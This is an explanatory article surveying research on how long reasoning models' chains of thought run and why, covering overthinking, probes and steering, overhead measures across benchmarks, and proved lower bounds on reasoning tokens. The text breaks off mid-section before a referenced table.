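# Is the Length of a Reasoning Model's Thinking Set by the Model or by the Task?

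## Reasoning traces and the two accounts of their length

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released an early and influential one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The intermediate reasoning is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI's developer guide says that traces range from a few hundred tokens (the short units of text that models read and write) to tens of thousands, depending on how complex the problem is. Complexity cannot be the only influence, though, because models differ in how much they write on the same problems. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote responses nearly five times as long as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet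 and was about as accurate. Either DeepSeek-R1 tends to write at length, a tendency that one might remove, or it needs those tokens to get the answers right.

### How a trace ends

A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about three-quarters of an English word per token, so a trace of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words long. Users of OpenAI's models do not see the reasoning tokens, but they pay for them as output.

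Language models write one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one and appends it to the text. The vocabulary of a typical reasoning model includes an end-of-thinking token, which closes the trace and starts the answer. As *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) describes, this token is a candidate in the same draw as all the others, and the reasoning ends when the software draws it. No separate check determines whether the problem is solved, although a developer can cap the number of tokens.

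If the end-of-thinking token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at every step, traces would average 1,000 tokens. Halving that chance would double the average, even if the problem stayed the same. Real probabilities vary with the text, but a small shift inside a model could still lengthen all its traces. This also makes it less surprising that a trace can continue after it stops being useful. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the model had derived the correct answer after 500 tokens but wrote another 452 before ending the trace.

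### Layers, activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model turns input text into probabilities for the next token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and passes the updated list to the layer above. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the top layer's list for the latest token, so that list must contain all the information that affects the next token, including whether to stop.

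Those lists are the model's activations, one vector of typically a few thousand numbers for each token at each layer. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can record them. The most informative activations for questions about length are those at the token that opens the trace. By that point the model has processed the whole question but written no reasoning, so any sign of the trace's eventual length must come from the question and the model.

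A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity from activations. Researchers collect the activations *h* for many questions, together with the length *y* of the trace that followed each one, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · h + b* comes as close as possible to *y*. They then test the formula on questions left out of the fit. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate probe at each layer. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about trace length in a simple form. It does not show that the model uses this information, because activations can carry information that never affects the output.

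Answering that question requires an intervention. Researchers can add a steering vector *r* to the model's activations *h* while it writes, changing them to *h + λr*, where *λ* sets the strength and a negative *λ* subtracts the vector. Sheng and colleagues compute *r* as the difference between the average activations on hard questions and on easy ones. If adding *r* changes the length of the trace, then length depends causally on something that *r* captures. But *r* contains whatever distinguishes the hard questions from the easy ones, so the result would not show which of those differences affects length.

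### Three things called verbosity

The word "verbosity" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The simplest definition of verbosity is total length. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, uses the word for the number of output tokens. By this definition, a tight 10,000-token solution to an olympiad problem is more verbose than a rambling 900-token answer to an arithmetic problem, though most people would not use the word that way.

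A trace can also be longer because it uses more words for the same steps. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) asked models to reason using only numbers, in bullet points, or without proper grammar. On a set of university-level mathematics questions, dropping proper grammar cut GPT-4o's token count from 586 to 189, while accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. GPT-4o is a conventional model, so its working appears in the reply itself. OpenAI's "verbosity" setting controls the length of the visible reply, while a separate setting, reasoning effort, controls the trace. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, the same request for a poem produces 560, 849 and 1,288 output tokens at low, medium and high verbosity.

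Traces also grow longer through repeated checking, where the model reaches an answer and then tests it or solves the problem again. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, separated checking from wordiness by pairing shorter and longer traces in which the same model followed the same plan on the same question. A second model labeled the extra text without knowing which trace was correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in pairs where only the longer trace was correct than in pairs where only the shorter one was. Verification was more common when only the longer trace was correct, in reasoning models from DeepSeek and other developers. Cutting checking may therefore do harm even when cutting the same amount of padding would not. The two can be hard to separate in training. When Mistral's developers added more long reasoning to their training data,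 scores on science and mathematics benchmarks improved, but the model also began to reflect and backtrack excessively.

The dispute over trace length requires a stricter definition of verbosity than any of these. In this stricter sense, verbosity is the number of tokens a model writes relative to the work the task requires. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as overhead, the number of tokens written per unit of some external measure of workload.

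### How the question arose

In December 2024, three months after o1-preview came out, Chen, Xu and colleagues asked o1-type and conventional models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, 2024). The o1-type models used 1,953% more tokens on average, roughly twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, completing the first at token 39. In later solutions, it counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

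Chen and colleagues called this overthinking, a term now used for reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. It occurred on harder problems as well as trivial sums. They ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary school to competition level, and found that in more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already gave it.

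On the competition problems, however, total tokens rose steadily with difficulty, while the number of separate solutions fell. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the easiest two levels and 3.0 on the hardest two. Length therefore depended partly on the task, but the responses also contained extra tokens that the task did not explain. Later work has tended to start from one of these two findings.

### Three accounts of length

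On the internal account, verbosity is a property of the model. Training gives the model a tendency towards long or short traces, and this tendency exists as a pattern in the activations that researchers can read and adjust. Sheng and colleagues argue more specifically that the activations encode roughly how long the trace will be before the model writes the first word of reasoning. They report support for this from probes and steering, mostly on models built from the Qwen series. The way models are trained also gives some reason to expect such a tendency. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Thinking?* that developers typically reward only the correctness of the final answer, which gives the model no incentive to shorten a trace to the length the problem needs.

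The task account holds that a problem requires a minimum amount of reasoning. Lee and colleagues propose that each question has, for a given model, a minimum number of reasoning tokens, which they call token complexity. On their account, the model answers correctly if its reasoning has at least that many tokens and incorrectly if it has fewer. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for such minimums. Only a limited amount of information can feed into the computation of any one token, so a problem that needs more must be spread over many tokens. For three tasks, one of which is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, they prove that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. The proof concerns an idealised transformer (the standard design of language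 models), but if real models share its limits, changing a model's habits cannot remove the bound, and a model that shortens its reasoning below it will get fewer answers right.

Palod and colleagues think the length of a trace mainly reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, and they doubt that it reflects the work the problem requires. This could be called the familiarity account. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the full record of a standard search algorithm solving it. The length of that record gave an exact measure of the maze's complexity. On new mazes from the same generator, the model's traces were about as long as the algorithm's records, but on mazes from some other generators, length was no longer related to complexity. On grids with no walls, the easiest problems, the model produced a valid path in only 5 of 100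 cases and sometimes wrote until it hit its limit of about 32,000 tokens. It is hard to say how far these results apply to commercial models, which have trained on far more varied text. Many of those models also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, whereas the maze model only learned to copy an algorithm.

### What each account predicts

Giving different models the same problem holds the task fixed. If the work alone determines length, models that solve the problem should use similar numbers of tokens, and any remaining differences should track ability, since a weaker model may need more steps. The internal account predicts wide gaps between equally able models, with the same models producing the longest traces across benchmarks. If length depends on familiarity, the ranking should change with the type of problem, according to what each developer trained on. On a logic benchmark,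 Kaiser and colleagues found that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly equal accuracy (0.76 and 0.75) but averaged 6,232 and 14,416 tokens. This gap is weaker evidence for the internal account than it seems, because Gemini often ran out of its token allowance before finishing and was usually right when it did finish, so the two models are less evenly matched than their scores suggest.

Forcing a model to write shorter traces shows what the missing tokens contributed. Under the task account, accuracy drops once the trace is cut below the minimum length the problem requires, which happens sooner on harder problems. In the strictest version, where models write only what they need, every cut lowers accuracy. The internal account implies that some tokens can be cut without reducing accuracy, and that more can be cut from a more verbose model. The familiarity account predicts the result less clearly,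 but it suggests that long traces on unfamiliar problems contribute little and can be cut with little loss of accuracy. Comparing a model's naturally short and long traces cannot replace this test because, as Wang and Reid warn, the long ones are disproportionately its harder attempts. Brown and colleagues found that a low token cap reduced accuracy much more than training the same model to stop at suitable points, at a similar average length. A loss of accuracy under a crude cap is therefore weak evidence that the task needed the missing tokens.

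A probe's success at predicting trace length from activations is consistent with all three accounts, because harder problems get longer traces and activations may well encode difficulty. A more informative test compares predictions from difficulty alone with predictions from difficulty plus activations. If the task account is right, adding activations should help little. If the internal or familiarity account is right, adding them should give a real improvement, but under the familiarity account that improvement should disappear after also controlling for how close each problem is to the training data. The test needs a fine-grained measure of difficulty, because with only a few grades, differences in difficulty within a grade will look like a property of the model.

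Steering experiments pose a similar problem. Any intervention that makes the end-of-thinking token more likely will shorten traces under either account, so distinguishing the accounts requires measuring accuracy too. If length is only a disposition of the model, moderate steering should shorten traces without reducing accuracy, whereas accuracy should fall if the task requires the tokens. If length depends on familiarity, a steering vector derived from one kind of problem should work poorly on problems of an unfamiliar kind.

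### Why the internal and task accounts can both be partly true

The two accounts exclude each other only in their strict versions. Lee and colleagues define their threshold for a question *and* a model, so even the minimum length depends partly on the model. A model that can do a multiplication in a single step needs fewer tokens than one that must write it out. The length of a trace that reaches the right answer is this minimum plus any surplus, and training could shape the surplus while the task still sets the minimum. For 2 plus 3, the minimum was at most 39 tokens and the surplus at least 862. Tomlinson and colleagues saw the same combination in much stronger models, whose token counts grew roughly in line with the size of the input, as the theory requires, but were often well above the required minimum. Commercial products are already designed as if both influences exist. OpenAI lets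 customers choose a level of reasoning effort, and says that its models still use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level.

The accounts can also overlap if the internal signal that governs length is an estimate of how much work the task will take. A probe would then be reading that estimate, a steering vector would be changing it, and length would still follow difficulty. The remaining disagreement would be about how often the estimate is too high, as it apparently is for 2 plus 3, and whether anyone can lower it on easy problems without also lowering it on hard ones.

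## Measuring verbosity apart from the work a task requires

A long trace is a sign of verbosity only if the problem could have been solved with a shorter one, so measuring verbosity requires an estimate of the necessary work that is independent of the trace. Kaiser and colleagues built a procedure around such an estimate and applied it to 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, and to 14 of those models on three other benchmarks. The procedure does not use the text of the trace, so it also works for commercial models whose developers hide that text.

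### Correct answers per thousand tokens

The procedure starts with three records for each problem: whether the answer was correct, how many tokens *T* the model generated (trace and final answer together), and whether the model hit the token limit before it finished. The first two give an efficiency score, the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

*E₀ = 1,000 × accuracy ÷ mean T*

The score divides total correct answers by total tokens. Scoring each problem separately and averaging the scores would let one lucky 10-token guess count as much as 100 correct solutions of 1,000 tokens each.

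Since a model has to finish in order to be right, accuracy is the completion rate multiplied by the accuracy among finished runs:

*E₀ = 1,000 × completion rate × accuracy when finished ÷ mean T*

The split matters because very different models can have the same low efficiency score. One may often reach the token limit before answering, another may finish quickly but give wrong answers, and a third may answer correctly but use many tokens. Shorter traces would be an obvious remedy only for the third.

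### Dividing length by workload

The next step is to assign each problem a workload *W*. A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people and then gives 20 to 250 statements, each changing something about everyone who meets certain conditions (for example, everyone in green socks puts on a red hat). The final question is about one person. A solver who tracks only that person must still check every statement's conditions and make the changes that apply, and *W* is the number of those checks and changes. The other benchmarks have cruder measures of workload. For GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, *W* is the number of steps in the reference solution. For ProofWriter, it is the depth of the required proof, and for ZebraLogic's logic grids, it is the number of constraints in the clues.

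Overhead is *T/W*. A model that uses 3,000 tokens on a puzzle that requires 150 checks and changes has an overhead of 20 tokens per operation.

Mean length is not simply mean workload times mean overhead, because a model's overhead may differ between small problems and large ones. A coupling term, κ (kappa), captures that difference:

*mean T = mean W × mean overhead × κ*

*κ = 1 + Cov(W, overhead) ÷ (mean W × mean overhead)*

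The covariance, Cov, is positive when overhead tends to rise with workload, which puts κ above 1. If overhead falls as problems grow, κ is below 1. Take three invented models that each solve a small problem (*W* = 10) and a large one (*W* = 30):

| Model | Tokens, small problem | Tokens, large problem | Overhead on each | Mean overhead | Mean *T* | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1,200 | 20 and 40 | 30 | 700 | 1.17 |
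| B | 400 | 600 | 40 and 20 | 30 | 500 | 0.83 |
| C | 300 | 900 | 30 and 30 | 30 | 600 | 1.00 |

All three have a mean workload of 20 and a mean overhead of 30. The product of these means is 600, and κ is the model's mean length divided by 600. When the work triples, model A uses six times as many tokens and model B uses one and a half times as many.

All 25 real models behaved like model B on CogniLoad, with κ between 0.24 and 0.60. They wrote more on larger puzzles, but the length grew less than proportionally with puzzle size. A fixed amount of writing per problem, such as restating the question and checking the final answer, would have this effect. Giving up early on hard puzzles would too, but Kaiser and colleagues found little sign of that. Among finished runs, wrong answers were on average 23% longer than right ones, and GPT-5's were 86% longer.

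### o4-mini against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Because o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate on CogniLoad, they are a good pair on which to try the method. o4-mini gave 0.123 correct answers per 1,000 tokens and Gemini 0.052, so o4-mini was about 2.4 times as efficient. That ratio breaks down as follows:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Factor in o4-mini's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 98% | 77% | 1.27 |
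| Accuracy when finished | 78% | 97% | 0.80 |
| Mean tokens | 6,232 | 14,416 | 2.31 |
| – from mean overhead | 24.4 | 53.0 | 2.18 |
| – from κ | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.06 |

The first two factors almost cancel, so length accounts for nearly the whole gap. Mean workload was the same for both models, about 490 operations per puzzle, and κ was similar, so the difference in length comes almost entirely from mean overhead.

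Gemini's extra tokens may have contributed to its higher accuracy on the puzzles it finished, so they were not necessarily wasted, although those puzzles were probably the easier ones. Among correct answers alone, Gemini still averaged 11,817 tokens to o4-mini's 5,532. The best evidence that the puzzles don't require that many tokens is that o3 solved 89% of them with a mean of 5,869 tokens and an overhead of 19.8. However, o3's result doesn't show whether Gemini, with its own way of working, could have solved them with fewer tokens.

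### How widely overhead varies

Mean overhead on CogniLoad ranged from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per operation, a ninefold spread, and the models at both ends were weak. MiMo-7B-RL had the lowest overhead but solved only 6% of the puzzles, so its brevity is not worth imitating. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, had the highest overhead and solved 19%.

Comparing models of similar ability gives a smaller range. Overheads ranged from 19.8 to 53.0 among the five models with at least 75% accuracy, and from 21.3 to 66.5 among the seven with accuracy between 46% and 51%. A factor of about three is therefore a fairer estimate of how much verbosity varies at a given level of ability, at least on these puzzles.

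Recent models differ by similar or larger factors in raw thinking length. *RealityBench* (2026) tests how well models that read images can document physical work. On the same 1,378 items, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 4,903 thinking tokens and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 482, while their replies averaged 143 and 39 tokens. These averages mix right and wrong answers, so unlike the CogniLoad comparison, they cannot separate verbosity from ability.

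### Do the same models stay verbose on other tasks?

The internal account predicts that the same models will be the most verbose on every benchmark. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight models by overhead on each of the four benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across the six pairs, the median correlation was 0.732 for overhead and 0.343 for accuracy. Models that used many tokens per unit of work on arithmetic tended to do the same on proofs and logic grids, but accuracy on one benchmark only weakly predicted accuracy on another.

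Overhead rankings carried over better than accuracy rankings in five of the six pairs, which is evidence against the explanation that weaker models need more tokens. If ability were the main cause of overhead, the two rankings should carry over about equally well. This evidence is not conclusive, because near-ties on an easy benchmark can reorder an accuracy ranking without any real change in ability.

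Other researchers have found the same stability with different models and tasks. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito ranked 12 open models by trace length on mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues controlled for ability more directly by having eight models try to fix 500 real software bugs, then comparing token use on the 230 that every model fixed and the 100 that none did. The models' relative token use was consistent across the two groups. Most of those tokens were input, since a coding agent rereads its growing history at every step, so the result concerns total token use, a broader measure than trace length.

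Together these results are good evidence for a model-level tendency and are hard to reconcile with the strict task account. With only 14 models, though, each correlation is uncertain. The one for ProofWriter and ZebraLogic, for example, was 0.43, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.78. The median of 0.732 also depends on a workload scale that Kaiser and colleagues derived from the models' own solutions, and it falls to 0.58 on the scales built from the problems themselves.

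Coupling is the more serious limit. The correlations for κ ranged from −0.35 to 0.81, and all three pairs that included CogniLoad had negative ones. Five of the six intervals included zero. A model's average token use carries over between benchmarks, but the way its token use changes as problems get bigger does not, and the task account is about that change. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to units, since a step of arithmetic and a level of proof depth measure different things, and they treat κ as a description of one benchmark only. Whatever the reason, we can't assume that a model's overhead on small problems will hold on large ones.

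The tendency may also be narrower than the four benchmarks suggest, because all four involve arithmetic or deduction. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a wider mix of tasks to see whether models with lower list prices cost less to use. Dividing their bills for two Google models by the price of output tokens ($12 per million for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $3 for Gemini 3 Flash) gives approximate token counts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Pro wrote five to six times as many tokens as Flash. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Flash wrote about eight times as many as Pro. If each model had a single level of verbosity, the order would not reverse between tasks. The familiarity account explains the reversal more easily, but this is only a guess without knowing what Google trained each model on.

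### Thirty models and one small file

Surplus tokens are easy to see when a task requires almost no work. For six months, the developers of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, repeatedly told AI models to add the word HELLO to a file called HELLO.txt. The prompt already described the folder, which was empty, so one command was enough. VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) covers 50,974 runs by 30 models, identified only by letters.

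All the models succeeded most of the time. The shortest successful runs took about 50 output tokens, while the models' averages ranged from 55 to 3,676. Some of the extra tokens went to planning. Each of the 16 models whose planning could be measured planned first in at least half of its runs. One model listed the contents of the empty folder in 96% of its runs. The three models with the highest averages mostly wrote out their reasoning and reconfirmed what the task was. Fewer actions did not always mean fewer tokens, since one model took the direct route in 73% of its successful runs and still averaged more than 400 tokens.

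A "mini" model had the highest average, although VS Code's team had expected larger models to overthink more. In one family, the larger model averaged 160 tokens and the smaller one 485. The team thinks newer generations overthink less whatever their size, which would mean the difference comes from training.

Because the job and the result were the same for every model, the work required cannot explain a range of nearly seventy to one. But κ cannot be estimated from a single trivial task. A model that spends 3,600 tokens on a five-letter file might be no more verbose than others on a job with 30 steps, where, as the team points out, planning can prevent serious mistakes. Some evidence suggests that the gaps narrow as the work grows. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared 2025 models by expressing each one's token count as a multiple of what the most concise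 commercial models used. The worst multiple was about ten for questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia, and about three for competition mathematics. A fixed overhead of tokens on each question would produce this pattern and would also push κ below 1.

### The same model on the same question

Trace length varies even when the model and problem stay the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 60 AIME problems six times on three models. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio on any one problem was 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

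Neither account predicts this in its simple form, since a minimum length or a fixed disposition in the model would be the same for all six runs. The variation most likely comes from the random draw of tokens, which can lead one run straight to a good method and another to a dead end. Some of the short runs may also have been wrong, since the study analyses cost separately from correctness. The amount of variation depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) finds the same for redundancy within traces, which varied more between runs for DeepSeek-R1 than for QwQ. In the coding study by Bai and colleagues, the highest token count among runs of the same task was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

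With this much random variation between runs, comparing models on a few single runs is nearly useless unless the gap is very large. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many, and both were right. Variation between repeated runs would explain only about a sixfold gap, even if GPT-5.2's run was unusually short and Gemini's unusually long. Averages over a whole benchmark are much steadier. When Kaiser and colleagues kept only a tenth of their CogniLoad problems, mean overhead typically changed by about 1%, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

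### Runs that hit the limit

Some of the worst problems with averages come from the token limit. A truncated run is shorter than what the model would have written and counts as a wrong answer, so a verbose model looks both less verbose and less able than it is. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for the question and output together, to fit the model with the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only 72% of its puzzles within that limit. Excluding truncated runs does not help, because it removes the longest traces, which tend to come from the hardest problems.

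A higher token limit helps only up to a point. On the Chinese logic benchmark *HyperLogic* (2026), GLM-5.3 reached the 131,000-token limit without a usable answer in 99 of 585 runs. Some runs would probably never end, whatever the limit. By one measure, about half the text at the end of truncated CogniLoad runs was repetition, which suggests that many of those models were stuck in loops.

Loops can also inflate an average length. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning turned on. On one benchmark, Grok 4.20 wrote 870,000 tokens without reasoning and 48,000 with it, and the paper excludes the pair from its totals as a probable malfunction. Reports of average length need to include the completion rate, and a median is a useful check on a mean.

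### Tokens that nobody outside can count

For most commercial models, outsiders must rely on the developer's count of reasoning tokens. Nous Research found many of these counts unreliable. Some covered only the summary of the trace that the user sees, and others exceeded the total for the whole response. Nous Research instead used billed output tokens, which include both the trace and the reply. Anthropic reports a single output figure for its models, so *RealityBench* estimated the trace by subtracting the length of the visible reply. According to *Think Fast* (2026), reasoning counts for OpenAI's o3-mini come in multiples of 64, which hardly matters for a long trace but makes the count for a short one imprecise. Users cannot verify any of these numbers, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that charging by the token gives providers a reason to inflate them.

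Counting only the hidden trace can also exaggerate the difference between models. In the lottery example, GPT-5.2 put much of its working in the visible reply, which was longer than its trace. Counting all output reduces the gap with Gemini from twenty-fivefold to twelvefold.

Different models also divide text into tokens differently, but this matters little for comparisons like these. When Kaiser and colleagues recalculated their efficiency scores using characters instead of tokens, no model's rank changed by more than one place.

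Effort settings matter far more. Moon (2026) found in *The Price of Thinking* that leaving the setting blank means medium effort for the GPT-5.6 models and high effort for Claude Fable 5, so comparing models at their defaults partly compares different effort levels. The price-reversal study ran GPT-5.2 at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking. Its most striking result was that Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much to run as Haiku despite a lower list price. Because Haiku ran without extended thinking, this result is little help in judging how verbose the two are when both reason. The study's general finding does not depend on that pair. In the second version, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found across 12 tasks that the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons, partly because of differences in thinking tokens.

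### Workload scales that depend on the models

Overhead can be measured only as accurately as the workload in its denominator, and most tasks don't come with a count of the operations they require. Human judgement is a weak substitute. In the bug-fixing study, developers' estimates of how long each fix would take had a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens the models used (Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same data). About 7% of the fixes that developers estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average fix estimated at over an hour.

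Kaiser and colleagues offer another substitute, called solver-derived workload. They rank a pool of reference models by correct answers per 1,000 tokens. A problem's workload is the number of tokens used by the highest-ranked model that answered it correctly. The method works for any benchmark with an answer key. It also gives nearly the same overhead rankings as the scales built from the problems, with correlations between 0.94 and 1.00.

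The drawback is that one model largely sets the scale. The top-ranked model supplied the workload for 69% of the ProofWriter problems and for more than 90% on each of the other three benchmarks. If that model is wordy on a certain kind of puzzle, its extra words are counted as required work, and every other model looks more concise there. Kaiser and colleagues tested for this by removing the best reference models and recalculating. On three of the benchmarks, the overhead rankings barely changed. On CogniLoad, removing the top three lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.77 for overhead and to 0.24 for κ. Changing the reference models can therefore leave rankings by mean overhead intact, but it often undermines claims about how a model's overhead grows with difficulty.

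Even a workload measure built from the problem itself assumes that the model solves the problem rather than recalling the answer. Moon found that Claude Sonnet 5, at low effort, correctly answered two AIME problems from 2025 in about ten tokens each, which suggests that it remembered the answers. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition. If a model already knows the answer, the number of steps in a reference solution doesn't measure the work left to do. These scales also don't provide lower limits like the ones that Tomlinson and colleagues prove for simple tasks. An overhead of 20 tokens per operation can be judged high or low only by comparison with other models, and all of them may be writing more than they need.

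## Estimating the fewest reasoning tokens a task allows

The task account depends on the minimum number of reasoning tokens needed to solve a problem. Researchers have estimated that number in two ways. Some make a model answer the same question with different amounts of reasoning and look for the length below which it starts to fail. Others prove that no transformer of a certain kind, however well trained, can solve a problem with fewer tokens than some bound.

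### Finding a threshold for each question

Lee and colleagues took the first approach with five conventional models and 500 questions from each of three mathematics benchmarks. They asked each question 31 times, each time with a different instruction about how to write the working. Many instructions limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others required Chinese, bullet points or no spaces, and one required the final answer alone. The responses to each question varied in length, and some were right and some wrong.

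To estimate a question's token complexity, they tried each of the 31 response lengths as a cut-off. A response fits a cut-off if it is at least that long and right, or shorter and wrong. The estimate is the cut-off that the most responses fit. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one competition question, the estimate was about 53 tokens, which 29 of the 31 responses fit. If the model never answers a question correctly, the token complexity is infinite.

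On average, between 90% and 97% of responses fitted this pattern, depending on the model and the benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and colleagues tested each cut-off on the same responses they had used to choose it. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, also fits perfectly even if length has no effect on the answer. Their plot of accuracy against average length is more convincing, because nearly all 31 instructions fell on a single curve. Telling a model to write in Chinese or in bullet points affected accuracy mainly by changing the length of its responses, although results for weaker models on harder questions fell further from the curve.

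If the thresholds are right, a model reaches its best accuracy with the fewest tokens by using exactly the threshold on every question it can solve and none on the others. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 266 tokens when told to think step by step and 190 when told to be concise, while the average calculated from the thresholds was 24. Lee and colleagues estimated the best possible compression at 3.2 to 11.2 times across models and benchmarks, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku on MATH-500, where it was 2.6. Telling models to "be concise" achieved 1.2 to 1.4 times.

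No instruction is likely to achieve the best possible compression, since the model would have to know each question's threshold in advance. Lee and colleagues came closest by asking for the answer alone, then asking for full working only if the answer was wrong. This method requires a perfect checker. They also tested a method in which GPT-4o first guesses how many tokens a question needs. The resulting lengths had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the thresholds, compared with 0.54 when they told GPT-4o to drop proper grammar. The model therefore already matched its length to the question to some extent, and asking it to plan did not improve the match.

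### Two models with different minimums

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 97% of the GSM8K questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95%, but Haiku's average threshold on the same questions was 42.4 tokens, more than twice Sonnet's 17.9. If the task alone set the minimum, the two averages would be about the same. Sonnet can probably do some steps internally that Haiku has to write out.

This rules out the strictest form of the task account, but not the form in which each model has its own minimum for each question. Training can also lower that minimum, so some of the tokens a task seems to require may be needed only because the model cannot yet do certain steps without writing them out.

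The measured thresholds have further weaknesses as evidence for the task account. They come from 31 instructions, and another instruction might succeed with fewer tokens, so they cannot show that any token is necessary. They also come from conventional models solving mathematics problems in a few hundred tokens, and reasoning models may behave differently.

### How much information can reach one token

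Tomlinson and colleagues prove their lower limits for an idealised transformer called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which they introduced in 2025. Its definition specifies how much information can feed into a single token.

Imagine cutting the input in two at any point. A transformer's tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the first part without knowing what the second part contains. In a BAPO, information from the first part can reach the next token in only two ways:

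- as a summary of at most *a* bits, which the model writes before it knows the second part;
- as at most *b* individual tokens, which the model looks up once it does know the second part.

The model sees the second part in full. A problem is easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, wherever the cut falls. "Oracle" means that the model can do unlimited computation to write the summary and produce the next token, so it is limited only by the amount of information that crosses the cut.

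Finding the item at a given position in a list is easy because it takes one look-up. Majority, the problem of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, is hard. The natural summary is a count of the ones so far, and storing that count takes more bits as the string grows, eventually more than any fixed *a*. Reasoning helps because the model can read its earlier reasoning tokens at later steps, so it can use them to keep a running count, for example.

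### Why majority needs more tokens as the input grows

The proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose the summary is one bit. Take three possible first parts that differ only in three positions and have equal numbers of ones and zeros everywhere else. Those three positions contain three ones in the first version, two in the second and one in the third. A bit has only two values, so at least two of the versions must have the same summary.

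For example, these could be the versions with three ones and two ones, followed by 001 as the second part of the input. Outside the balanced portion, one input then has four ones and two zeros, which is a majority, and the other has three of each, which is not. The model has the same summary and second part in both cases. A longer summary does not prevent this, because the proof can always use more versions than there are possible summaries.

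The model could still detect the difference by looking up one of the three positions. To prevent this, the proof first determines which positions the model would look up, then constructs versions whose digits differ only in other positions. The model then receives the same information about both inputs and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

Every reasoning token gives the model another *b* look-ups, so the proof has to fill more positions. But if the number of reasoning tokens grows more slowly than the input, a long enough input has room for all those positions, and the model never reads the digits that differ between the two inputs. It then writes the same first reasoning token for both inputs, the same second token, and so on until it gives the same answer. To be right on every input, the model must therefore write a number of tokens at least proportional to the input's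 length. This is true however the model writes its trace, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

### Bounds for other problems

Tomlinson and colleagues prove similar bounds for two more problems. In triplet matching, the model must decide whether a list contains two numbers that, added to its last number, give a multiple of some fixed number. The minimum number of reasoning tokens grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. In graph reachability, the model must decide whether a route leads from one given point to another along a set of one-way links, and the minimum grows at least in proportion to the number of links.

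*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds from a different idealisation of the transformer. A real transformer layer has several attention heads, each mixing information from many earlier tokens. In a hard-attention transformer, each head reads only the one position it scores highest. The number of heads and layers stays fixed as the input grows. The table shows how fast the number of reasoning tokens must grow with the input, and a dash means the paper states no bound.

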